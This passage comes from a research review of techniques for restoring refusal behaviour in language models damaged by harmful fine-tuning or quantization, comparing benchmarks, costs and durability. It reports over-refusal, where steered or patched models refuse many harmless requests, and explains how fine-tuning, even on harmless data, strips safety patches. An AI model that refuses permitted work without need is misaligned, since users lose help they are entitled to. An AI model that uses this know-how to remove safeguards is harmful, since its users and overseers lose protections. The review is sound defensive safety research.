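The selection saves time, but utility rose as the patch covered more weights, which undercuts the paper's claim that the selection protects utility. The default τ is 60%, far more than the few percent that Wei and colleagues isolated, and Q-resafe does not exclude weights that also matter for ordinary answers. A τ of zero means no patch at all, so the jump to 42.2% at that setting shows only that patching helps, though the paper treats it as evidence that identifying safety-critical weights is essential. Training a random 20% or 60% of the weights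 would test the selection properly.

At Q-resafe's default rank of 2,048, the two LoRA matrices for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix together have as many entries as the matrix itself. Q-resafe was still faster than ordinary DPO. On the LLM-QAT model, DPO reached an ASR of 1.5% in 9.6 GPU hours, and Q-resafe reached 1.6% in 1.2 hours. On the QLoRA model, both reached 2.4%, DPO in 3.8 hours and Q-resafe in 1.2 hours.

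For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a training-free version that keeps the selected weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to four. This brought Llama's ASR to within 1.3 points of the unquantized model's in every setting. But if this version used the default τ, 60% of the weights would stay at 16 bits. The average would then be 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, and the model would shrink by 30% instead of 75%.

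### Repairing a model while quantizing it

*Q-realign* instead addresses a model that has already lost refusals through fine-tuning. It starts from the premise that fine-tuning brings a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts closer together. This needn't contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that probes could still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning, because the two groups of activations can move closer and remain distinguishable.

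The method first trains a probe for each layer of the original aligned model, using about 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. This takes about ten minutes without a GPU, and the probes work for every model fine-tuned from that original. The deployer then quantizes the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, choosing how to scale its numbers and where to cut off extreme weights. For harmless prompts, the best settings are those that leave the layer's output unchanged. For harmful prompts, they are those that minimize

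log(1 + e^(−s))

where s is the probe's score, which is positive on the harmful side of its boundary. A harmful prompt with a score of −2 costs 2.13, and one with a score of 2 costs 0.13.

The scaling would cancel out exactly if nothing were rounded, so the repair must come from the rounding and the cutoffs. Quantization always introduces errors, and Q-realign in effect adjusts these errors so that they push harmful prompts back across the boundary. This step needs only 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and no example refusals.

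Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with 0–20% harmful examples mixed in left it with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 37.3%. Q-realign lowered the ASR to 7.6%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. Safe LoRA lowered the ASR only to 30.5%. With 10% harmful examples, Q-realign lowered the ASR from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, while accuracy fell by about two points.

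Those results are for eight-bit weights and activations. With 10% harmful training data, Llama's ASR was 8.7% at eight bits and 13.6% with four-bit weights and 16-bit activations. With weights and activations both at four bits, ASR fell to 2.9%, but *Q-realign* rightly calls that low figure meaningless, because MMLU accuracy was 28.4%, barely above guessing, and the answers became less coherent.

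Repairing a 7B model took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 GB of memory on an A6000, or about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The fine-tuning had taken 14.5 hours. The main tests don't show whether the repair causes needless refusals.

### Preventing the loss

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, try to keep quantization from weakening safety in the first place. Ordinary methods make the quantized model imitate the original. Theirs also pushes it away from the base model, which never had safety alignment:

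KL(aligned‖quantized) − α · KL(base‖quantized)

The first term covers the aligned model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the aligned and base models differ most. Training uses 128 samples of ordinary text and adjusts only how the method transforms the weights and activations before rounding.

The push away from the base model can carry the quantized model past the aligned one. Suppose the aligned model gives "I" and "Sure" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With α at 0.75, a quantized model that matches the aligned one exactly has a loss of −1.02, but one that gives "I" a probability of 0.95 has a lower loss, −1.41. The loss keeps falling without limit as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero. According to the paper's appendix, an exact match is the best possible result when α is 1 and all tokens are included,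 but in this example the loss falls without limit there too. In practice, adjusting only the transformations limits how far the model can move. However, two variants that chose their tokens differently did collapse in their ability to predict ordinary text at an α of 1.

With four-bit weights and activations, the method scored 60.1% on SafetyBench for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 57.5% for OSTQuant, the best existing method tested, and 62.6% for the unquantized model. The gains over OSTQuant were only 0.8 points on Llama-2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so it measures safety knowledge rather than refusal. Wee and colleagues also tested Qwen2-7B on harmful requests, and their method had the lowest ASR of those compared.

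Even the gain on Llama-3.1 is uncertain. As α rose from 0.1 to 1, the SafetyBench score went from 58.6% to 58.7%, 58.1%, 60.1% and 59.0%, and the headline result is the highest of these. The method is still quick enough to try if the deployer has the base model. It takes 26 minutes on one GPU for Llama-2-7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant.

### A learned prefix

A provider may want to leave the weights unchanged so that a safety patch can't damage the model's skill at a customer's task. The smallest such patch is a prefix that Arif and colleagues trained to make one model answer like a safer one.

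Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama-2-7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix's 50 artificial tokens add up to only 204,800. Training can set these numbers to values that don't match any real word. The prefix influences the answer through the attention heads, much as a system prompt does.

At 16-bit precision the patch takes up about 400 kilobytes, so a provider could keep a different one for each customer. *Patching LLM Like Software* proposes the patch for small, frequent fixes. It adds 50 tokens to the start of every request, but these tokens never change, so the provider can process them once and reuse the result.

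In *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, Yu, Chen and colleagues try to reduce over-refusal with an even smaller prefix. They train one artificial token, or about 4,096 numbers, to help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look harmful.

### A side network for each fine-tuned model

A prefix trained for one model may not suit a fine-tuned version of it. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) instead generates a new patch for each fine-tuned model. The patch is a small side network that reads the main model's activations and scores each request between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

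Training a side network for every customer would be slow, so a second network, called a hypernetwork, produces its weights:

1. The provider fine-tunes copies of the base model on 18 different datasets and trains a side network for each copy, using about 7,000 harmful examples and prompts from that copy's own dataset.
2. The hypernetwork learns to predict each side network's weights from the copy's average activations at every layer. It also learns from how well the predicted side network separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.
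3. For a new customer, the provider runs 50 prompts from the customer's task through the fine-tuned model, averages the activations and gives them to the hypernetwork. This takes less than a minute on one GPU and requires no harmful data.

Aliev and colleagues repeated the first two steps three times, each time holding out four of the 22 datasets for testing. The table shows averages over the 12 held-out models for each base model. One-shot repair, the method of Zhang, He and colleagues, trains the model on a single refusal.

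| Model and repair | ASR, BeaverTails | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, HEx-PHI | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no repair | 22.4% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, one-shot | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, HyperSafe | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, no repair | 19.2% | 18.6% | 30.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, one-shot | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2-7B, HyperSafe | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 72.8% |

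One-shot repair lowered task scores far more here than in its original tests, where they barely changed. On a set of science questions, it cut Llama's accuracy from 86.6% to 18.8%. HyperSafe's largest losses were about 3.5 points, on news classification and general instructions. Even a method that doesn't change the weights can reduce task accuracy, since wrongly refusing a question counts as a wrong answer.

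The comparison with Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter safety classifier, is less convincing. Aliev and colleagues report rates of 53.6% on BeaverTails for Llama Guard and 0.1% for HyperSafe. But the unprotected Llama models gave harmful answers to only 22.4% of those prompts on average, and a filter in front of a model can't raise that share. The 53.6% is apparently the share of prompts Llama Guard failed to flag, including many that the models would have refused anyway.

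It is also unclear how much each model needs its own side network. A side network generated for a LoRA model worked equally well on a version with full-parameter fine-tuning, lowering the average ASR from 14.6% to 0.1%. A natural way to test this would be to compare the individual side networks with a single one shared by all the models.

The side network adds 3–4% to the number of parameters. It scores every request once but adds no computation per token in an ordinary answer. Preparing each base model takes more computation, because it requires 18 rounds of fine-tuning and training 18 side networks.

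Over-refusal could be a problem. When the researchers left harmless prompts out of one part of the hypernetwork's training, the side networks blocked so many ordinary questions that accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9%. The full method avoids this on ordinary tasks, but the researchers didn't test it on jailbreaks or on harmless requests that sound alarming.

### Restoring the refusal direction

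A third way to restore refusal without changing the weights is to correct the activations as the model runs. If a damaged model's activations contain too little of the refusal direction, a provider could add the missing amount. Suppose the aligned model's activations contain 6 units of that direction for a harmful request and the damaged model's contain 1. A repair strength of 1 adds the missing 5 units, and a strength of 2 adds 10.

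*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) tested this on versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that had lost refusal in different ways. Models with the refusal direction removed recovered strongly. Those damaged by reinforcement learning recovered only partly, and those damaged by supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers hardly recovered at all. The order was the same for both base models.

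One-shot repair and TRACE both restored refusal after supervised fine-tuning by changing the weights, so the damage isn't necessarily permanent. It probably extends beyond one direction, which would explain why correcting that direction isn't enough. The difference between the two kinds of training may also come from the learning rate, which was 100 times as high in the supervised runs, or from chance, since Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

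The repair is also more useful for diagnosis than as a patch. It compares the damaged model with the aligned one on every request, so a provider would have to run both. The provider could then use the aligned model alone to determine which requests to refuse.

### Side effects of changing activations

Practical steering methods don't need a second model, but they can also make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with requests that closely resemble the ones a patch is meant to fix.

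They started with 15,314 harmful prompts and eight open models, and selected 50 prompts per model that the model had answered harmfully. For each prompt, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless neighbors, five with the same structure as the original and five with its alarming words. The benchmark has two scores:

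- *Harmful neighbor correction* is the share of the original prompt and its 19 variants that the patched model refuses.
- *Benign neighbor preservation* is the share of the ten harmless neighbors that it does not refuse.

A model that refuses everything scores 100% and 0%. The WildGuard classifier identified the refusals, and its labels matched those of human judges on 92.6% of a sample.

Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods. AST always applies the same push toward refusal. CAST applies it only when a request's activations match certain patterns. AdaSteer varies the strength of the push with the request, and AlphaSteer learns a limited push meant to leave ordinary requests unaffected. Each cell shows correction first, then preservation.

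| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1% / 98.6% | 32.2% / 99.2% | 31.2% / 97.1% | 18.2% / 98.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% / 94.2% | 73.2% / 95.8% | 87.7% / 73.8% | 65.8% / 94.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% / 84.4% | 77.2% / 96.0% | 88.5% / 65.3% | 87.6% / 86.7% |
| AST | 95.6% / 66.8% | 89.9% / 63.2% | 88.4% / 47.8% | 87.1% / 28.4% |
| CAST | 82.5% / 82.4% | 67.5% / 91.4% | 81.5% / 70.8% | 58.5% / 76.8% |

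Even without steering, the models refused 18–40% of the slightly reworded harmful prompts, although each model had answered the original versions.

AST's constant push did the most harm. With AST, Gemma refused 87.1% of the harmful prompts and 71.6% of the harmless ones, a difference of 15.5 points. The difference was 17.0 points without steering, so AST made Gemma refuse far more often without making it any better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. AdaSteer raised Gemma's difference to 74.3 points, so steering can be selective.

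The results for Llama suggest that easier tests can understate how often steering makes a model refuse harmless requests. In AdaSteer's original evaluation on XSTest and OKTest, steering made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct slightly more willing to answer harmless questions. Here, AdaSteer raised refusals of harmless neighbors from 2.9% to 34.7%. The settings may have differed, but the neighbors were also much closer than the XSTest and OKTest questions to the requests that the patch had to block.

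General benchmarks can miss such damage. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points but its preservation score by 26.3. On Mistral, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer instead lowered MMLU accuracy by 10–12 points but the preservation score by only about three. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test.

The two groups of harmless neighbors also help to identify which kinds of harmless requests a patch wrongly refuses. AlphaSteer on Llama mostly refused requests with the same structure as a harmful one, while CAST on Gemma refused more of those that shared the harmful request's alarming words. A developer could then add harmless examples of the kind that the patch gets wrong. The two scores are not specific to steering, so the same test would work for Q-resafe, HyperSafe or a learned prefix.

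## How do the methods compare in safety, utility and cost?

Repair methods are hard to rank from the papers that introduced them. Seth and colleagues count more than thirty methods and note that a typical paper uses its own damaged model, its own judge and its own choice of methods to compare against. Datasets also vary. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) looked at 24 recent defenses against harmful fine-tuning and found that over 60% used a combination of datasets that no other paper used. Some papers test several methods under the same conditions, but usually to show that their own new method is better.

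### The TRACE comparison

In July 2026, Li and colleagues compared TRACE, their patch trained in advance, with five other repairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. They simulated three customers who uploaded only harmful examples. One uploaded 100 from the Shadow Alignment dataset, another 500 from PureBad, and the third 1,000 from SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning updated all the weights and made five passes through each customer's data. The repaired models then responded to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Llama Guard 3 classified Llama's responses, and Qwen3Guard, a similar classifier, classified Qwen's. The table shows the safety rates.

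| Repair | Llama: 100 / 500 / 1,000 harmful examples | Qwen: 100 / 500 / 1,000 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% / 10% / 11% | 3% / 5% / 2% |
| RESTA | 99% / 15% / 8% | 10% / 3% / 3% |
| EnchTable | 100% / 16% / 10% | 10% / 21% / 4% |
| Safe LoRA | 18% / 8% / 23% | 4% / 53% / 38% |
| Safe Delta | 18% / 12% / 15% | 44% / 15% / 21% |
| One-shot | 100% / 67% / 13% | 36% / 53% / 2% |
| TRACE | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

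Three of the older methods repaired Llama almost perfectly after the 100 examples but failed after the 1,000. A provider that had tested only the smallest dataset would have missed these failures.

Li and colleagues also mixed the PureBad examples into data for three useful tasks. Each cell below lists results for dialogue summaries, database queries and mathematics, in that order.

| Repair | Llama: safety rate | Llama: task score | Qwen: safety rate | Qwen: task score |
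|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 20 / 12% | 47 / 76 / 40% | 2 / 4 / 1% | 50 / 77 / 59% |
| RESTA | 13 / 21 / 21% | 48 / 76 / 43% | 30 / 4 / 50% | 49 / 78 / 63% |
| EnchTable | 14 / 21 / 22% | 48 / 77 / 43% | 24 / 5 / 44% | 50 / 78 / 64% |
| Safe LoRA | 83 / 93 / 92% | 8 / 49 / 33% | 86 / 68 / 99% | 50 / 90 / 67% |
| Safe Delta | 98 / 98 / 98% | 37 / 69 / 2% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 44 / 61 / 78% |
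| One-shot | 47 / 35 / 33% | 47 / 75 / 40% | 24 / 7 / 40% | 49 / 77 / 58% |
| TRACE | 100 / 98 / 100% | 47 / 77 / 40% | 98 / 94 / 100% | 50 / 78 / 57% |

In this comparison, Safe LoRA and Safe Delta, which filter the customer's update, restored most refusals but sometimes destroyed the new skill. RESTA, EnchTable and one-shot repair reduced task performance only slightly but left most of the harmful behavior. Only TRACE avoided both problems.

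Staying close to the unrepaired model is a good result only if that model does its task well, and the mathematics scores raise some doubt that it does. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, who proposed one-shot repair, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 76.7% of the same kind of problems before fine-tuning and 84.9% after. The same model solved only 55% after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics data alone. The prompts may have differed, but the training was probably harsh enough to damage the skill it was meant to teach. Safe Delta raised the 55% to 71%, and Li and colleagues suggest that merging can restore some of the lost ability.

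Repair strength accounts for some of the differences between methods, so the comparison also covered a range of strengths. At its strongest, RESTA made the PureBad model 74.4% safe but left a harmless summarizing model with a summary score of 6.3%. With TRACE's patch in place of its own, RESTA reached 97.8% safety and a summary score of 46.3%, so most of its weakness came from its original patch, not from adding a patch to the weights. TRACE alone did slightly better, with 99.7% safety and a summary score of 50.4%.

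The ranking also depends on how long the customer trains. On Qwen with the 100 harmful examples, one-shot repair's safety rate fell from 36% to 23% as training increased from five passes to 30, while Safe Delta's rose from 44% to 83%. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports a related problem with defenses applied before fine-tuning, where continued harmful training raised harmfulness in all 72 defended runs.

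The main weakness of these tables is their reliance on safety classifiers as judges. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, found much less damage in the unrepaired models than the classifiers did, but it did not judge any of the methods compared with TRACE. Some of those methods' low safety rates may therefore come from classifier mistakes.

### Does one example restore refusal or not?

Zhang and colleagues reported that a single refusal fully restored safety, however many harmful examples came before it. Li and colleagues used the same question about bypassing security checks on the same Llama model, but got safety rates of 100%, 67% and 13%. The experiments differed in several ways.

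| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data | 100, 500 or 1,000 question-answer pairs | 100, 500 and 1,000 examples from three different datasets |
| Harmful training | Settings not given | All weights, five passes |
| Test | HEx-PHI, 330 requests | StrongREJECT, 313 requests |
| Judge | HarmBench's classifier | Llama Guard 3 |
| Llama 3.1 after repair | ASR of 0% in all three cases | Safety rates of 100%, 67% and 13% |

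The amount of harmful data is unlikely to be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues' repair worked after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and Li and colleagues' repair of Qwen worked better after 500 than after 100.

How the models were trained could matter more. Zhang and colleagues don't say how long they trained on the harmful data, so we can't tell whether their models had changed as much from the originals as Li and colleagues' models, which were trained at a fairly high learning rate of 0.00005. But Zhang and colleagues' models were also unsafe, with Llama reaching an ASR of 99.4% after 1,000 examples.

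A change of test set alone probably can't turn complete success into 13%, since both sets consist of plainly harmful requests. (Li and colleagues say that they chose StrongREJECT to follow the one-shot paper, but that paper reports HEx-PHI and AdvBench.)

Differences between the judges could explain much of the gap. Llama Guard and HarmBench's classifier gave widely different results for the Llama model that Liu and colleagues damaged with noise. If a repaired model writes confused answers, one judge could classify it as safe and the other as unsafe.

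The remaining explanation is the kind of harmful data, which seems the most likely reason for the differences within Li and colleagues' own results. They kept the judge and number of passes the same for each model, and one-shot repair did worst on SafeRLHF in both models. The easiest next test would be to score Li and colleagues' existing answers with HarmBench's classifier. If the 13% stayed low, the next step would be to train Zhang and colleagues' damaged models further on SafeRLHF and then repair them.

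Evidence is also mixed on whether one-shot repair reduces utility. The repair lowered task accuracy considerably in Aliev and colleagues' tests of HyperSafe. In Li and colleagues' tests, it cut the database score of a harmlessly fine-tuned Llama from 81% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues had measured no loss on that task, but they scored queries by the words they share with the correct one, so a query with one wrong column would still score well. Li and colleagues used a stricter test that compared the structure of the queries. However, the same repair lowered the score by only one point on the mixed database data and one point on Qwen, so the large drop may be peculiar to that particular model.

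A provider that finds one example insufficient could try a few dozen, as Guo and colleagues did after harmless fine-tuning.

### Results from other teams

In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) also compare Safe LoRA and Antidote, which deletes weights, with Panacea and their own method, Buffer-and-Reinforce. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples that mixed mathematics and harmful answers in varying proportions. A classifier then judged answers to requests from BeaverTails. Buffer-and-Reinforce attaches a temporary update that makes the model unsafe during the customer's training, so that the customer's update has less harm to learn. It then removes the temporary update and adds a safety patch. Panacea learns a disturbance to the weights during fine-tuning and applies it afterward.

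| Method | Harmful answers with 0 / 10 / 50 / 100% harmful data | Mathematics score with 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 / 75.2 / 80.7 / 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0 / 26.6 / 41.6 / 53.2% | 73.3% |
| Antidote | 22.2 / 27.2 / 49.8 / 58.1% | 75.0% |
| Panacea | 19.9 / 36.2 / 52.5 / 64.2% | 67.1% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7 / 8.1 / 8.2 / 8.8% | 76.6% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and for some methods the results varied widely between runs. With 50% harmful data, the spread was about 20 points for Antidote and 22 for Panacea, compared with 1.5 for Safe LoRA and 0.3 for Buffer-and-Reinforce. The eight-point difference between Safe LoRA and Antidote is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

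Ham and colleagues did tune the rivals, which makes the comparison fairer, but they had to decide how much safety to trade for accuracy. Deleting 1% of the weights with Antidote left 20.6% harmful answers and a mathematics score of 72.1%. They chose to delete 5%, which left 25.3% and 74.7%. A provider more worried about safety would have chosen differently. The choice of base model matters too. On Qwen3-4B, Safe LoRA lowered the mathematics score from 79.6% to 56.8%, and Antidote lowered it only to 76.5%. (The paper's average score for Safe LoRA over three base models, 79.4%, is a mistake, since the three scores average 69.5%.)

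Safe LoRA's results vary widely between papers. In its own paper, it fully restored Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety after harmful training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that Safe LoRA left no harmful answers on AdvBench for Llama-2-7B but 11.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3.0% for the paper's own method on the latter model. In the TRACE comparison, Safe LoRA did not make Llama any safer after training on the 100 harmful examples. But Li and colleagues may not have tested quite the same method, because they apparently built its filter from a patch trained on harmful answers, whereas the original filter uses the difference between the aligned and base weights.

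SafeTuneBed could settle such questions, because it runs every method on the same seven tasks with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful data. However, its first results are of little help in judging repair, because the discussion covers only ordinary LoRA and two defenses that act earlier, Vaccine (before the customer's fine-tuning) and Lisa (during it). On AdvBench, the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 13% to over 62% with ordinary LoRA as the harmful share grew, and from 17% to 49% with Lisa. The ASR comes from a keyword judge whose list of refusal phrases includes "Hello!" and "OpenAI", so a response that opens with "Hello!" and then gives harmful instructions would count as a refusal. TamperBench, the later benchmark from Hossain and colleagues, covers 21 open models but also tests defenses applied in advance.

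Two other comparisons focus on existing methods. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares ordinary training methods as repairs. DPO restored the most safety in most cases, but reduced utility somewhat. Seth and colleagues, whose SafeTune library collects other teams' methods, used SafeMerge to raise a damaged model's refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72.0% in under five seconds. The original model had refused 87.0%, so the repair recovered about half of the loss. Most papers introducing a new method report much better results, but this one is probably closer to what someone applying an existing method should expect.

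### Computing time, data and extra models

Li and colleagues timed each repair on Llama. The last column, calculated from their times, gives the number of customers at which TRACE starts to take less time in total.

| Repair | Preparation, once per base model | Time per customer | Customers needed for TRACE to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | 140 s | 6.7 s | 176 |
| EnchTable | 140 s | 430 s | 3 |
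| Safe LoRA | 218 s | 123 s | 9 |
| Safe Delta | 217 s | 27 s | 39 |
| One-shot | None | 15 s | 86 |
| TRACE | 1,245 s | 0.4 s | – |

The times exclude loading and saving the model, which can easily take longer than 0.4 seconds for a model with eight billion parameters. They also exclude the search for a good repair strength, which TRACE avoids.

Zhang and colleagues separately compared methods using Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on harmless database queries. Most of these methods act before or during the customer's fine-tuning, so they can't help someone whose model is already damaged.

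| Method | When it acts | ASR | Database score | Extra GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | 99.4% | – |
| Vaccine | Before | 14.6% | 99.4% | 1.09 |
| Lisa | During | 12.0% | 94.3% | 0.20 |
| BackdoorAlign | During | 6.9% | 91.5% | 0.21 |
| ConstrainedSFT | During | 3.3% | 98.5% | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS | During | 0.0% | 99.0% | 2.45 |
| Antidote | After | 10.8% | 92.5% | 0.04 |
| DirectionAlign | After | 2.1% | 96.8% | 1.33 |
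| One-shot | After | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.02 |

ConstrainedSFT is the 2024 training loss that protects the opening words of an answer. STAR-DSS matched one-shot repair on safety but took more than a hundred times as long. The test was fairly easy, since the unrepaired model still refused most requests.

Times from different papers are hard to compare because the hardware and the kind of fine-tuning differ. One-shot repair took 0.02 GPU hours (72 seconds) in its own paper and 15 seconds in Li and colleagues' tests. Safe LoRA took 53 seconds after LoRA fine-tuning in Ham and colleagues' tests. Buffer-and-Reinforce took 15 seconds per customer, after 30 minutes of preparation.

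The data and extra models a method needs may be a bigger obstacle than the time it takes. One-shot repair needs only one question and a refusal, while TRACE and Buffer-and-Reinforce each used about 10,000 examples. RESTA and EnchTable need a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, which someone has to keep secure. Safe LoRA needs the base weights, which not every developer publishes.

For most providers, the few seconds or minutes a repair takes will matter less than the time and compute needed to check that it worked. The SafeTuneBed experiments took about 200 GPU hours, including fine-tuning.

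### Weaknesses of the tests

The most serious gap in the evaluations is over-refusal. The main TRACE and one-shot tests don't measure it, Ham and colleagues report only harmful answers and task accuracy, and SafeTuneBed has no test for it. A repaired model could do well in all four while refusing many harmless requests, as long as it still summarized dialogues and solved mathematics problems. Seth and colleagues do report over-refusal separately from safety.

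Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, also score over-refusal, along with safety, help with cyberattacks, and general ability. Unusually, they test models that other people had fine-tuned and published. For eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, the average safety score was 4.9 points below that of Meta's aligned version. The eight include the base model, which never had that alignment, and the average loss is 3.1 points when the base model is excluded. One model scored 6.2 points higher on safety than Meta's. General ability, which covers knowledge and reasoning, fell more than safety did, by 9.5 points on average.

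This is far from the safety rates of 2–18% in Li and colleagues' harmful runs. The sample isn't random, since Han and Takahashi favored well-documented models and included some that people had deliberately made unsafe. But it suggests that many real models need only a light repair, and that over-refusal is a larger risk for them than remaining harm. Han and Takahashi's own patch, a small weight update based on a safety direction, raised the average safety score by 8.5 points with little change in over-refusal. SafetyLock, which steers activations, lowered the over-refusal score by 13.8 points, meaning that the models wrongly refused more.

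The other common weakness is chance. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to fine-tuning can alter safety results by a surprising amount. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports that the same defense, trained twice with identical settings, kept two refusals out of ten in one run and four in the other. Its overall score rose from 72 to 81 between the runs, close to the 82 of a competing method that had seemed clearly better.

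Larger test sets help, but they don't remove the variation between training runs, so Ham and colleagues' repeated runs are very useful. Li and colleagues don't report this variation for their safety rates. Where TRACE led after purely harmful training, it beat the next-best method by 33 to 77 points, which is probably too much to be luck. The difference of a few points between TRACE and Safe Delta on the mixed data could easily be luck.

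## Does a repaired model stay repaired?

A customer of a fine-tuning service may come back with more data, so a repaired model may soon be trained again. A good patch might make the model harder to damage than it originally was, or it might only return the model to its original state, which the same training would damage again.

### Five rounds of damage and repair

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (April 2026), researchers damaged and repaired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five times in a row. Each round of damage used 390 harmful questions, and each repair used 950 examples from safe-rlhf, a public safety dataset. After each step, three judge models voted on the model's answers to 1,900 unsafe questions.

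The repairs used ORPO, a method related to DPO. ORPO trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer, as SFT does, and also raises that answer's odds relative to those of the rejected one. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.8 and the rejected one 0.2, their odds are 4 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 16.

The repairs continued to work, but later ones tended to leave more unsafe answers than earlier ones. Later rounds of damage also tended to produce fewer unsafe answers. Since later repairs and later damage both had less effect, the model seems to have become harder to change in either direction, not just more resistant to damage. Utility declined modestly over the five rounds.

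A weaker repair dataset, 500 examples from hh-rlhf, soon stopped working. The first repair cut the rate of unsafe answers from 74% to 63%. After that, neither damage nor repair made much difference, and the rate settled at about 77%, compared with 35% for the original model.

One likely reason for the decline is that each round adds a new weight update to the earlier ones. A repair offsets the damage's effect on refusal, but it doesn't remove the damage from the weights. For example, if the damage lowered skill by 1 and refusal by 5, and the repair raised refusal by 5 but lowered skill by another 1, refusal would return to its starting level but skill would have fallen by 2. After five such rounds, skill would have fallen by 10. Even repairing the model with the same 390 questions that had damaged it, now paired with refusals as the preferred answers, did not exactly reverse the damage.

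In the study's single-round tests of six training methods, DPO usually repaired Llama best, except when the damage came from LoRA or QLoRA. Like DPO, LoRA could also reduce utility. In one repair with hh-rlhf, it cut the average score on four general benchmarks from 77.5 to 55.8, which the researchers attribute to the model following instructions less well. IA3, which trains only a few scaling factors, hardly affected utility but repaired little.

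Some repairs made a model less safe. Gemma-2-9B originally gave unsafe answers to only 2% of the questions, and most of the damaging methods had little effect on it. Repairing these mostly intact models with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO increased unsafe answers. The preference data may explain this, because a preferred answer only has to be safer than the rejected one. All three methods train the model to imitate the preferred answers, which could make a model less safe if it already refuses more firmly than those answers do. A provider should therefore test a model before repairing it, and skip the repair if the model is still safe.

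### Can harmless training remove a patch?

A model may also lose its added safety without any harmful data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a September test of this. The researchers took a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that no longer refused harmful requests and made it safer with LoRA updates, using probes on its activations as the training signal instead of example refusals. They then fine-tuned the safer versions and the original Llama on the same 400 conversations, varying the share that was harmful.

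The table shows the average harmfulness of answers to 40 requests. The StrongREJECT judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 by whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. In one of the two patched versions, the probes were adjusted after each update to the model, while in the other they were retrained from scratch.

| Fine-tuning data | Original Llama | Patched, adjusted probes | Patched, retrained probes |
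|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 400 conversations, none harmful | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 20% harmful | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 60% harmful | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 100% harmful | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Before fine-tuning, the first patched model looked as safe as the original Llama. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations then removed nearly all of its added safety but barely changed the original's safety. A safety test straight after a repair therefore can't show how long the repair will last. Fine-tuning on harmful data made all three models much less safe, although the first patched model remained somewhat less harmful than the original.

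The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that further training easily overrides a small LoRA update. The *elasticity* account makes a similar prediction. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes it, fine-tuning lets a model rebound toward the behavior it learned in pretraining. The pull of each earlier dataset is proportional to

(size of the dataset) × (change in the model's KL divergence from that dataset)

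For the same change in divergence, a dataset's pull on the model is proportional to the dataset's size. Llama's original safety alignment should therefore hold better than the patch if it used far more data.

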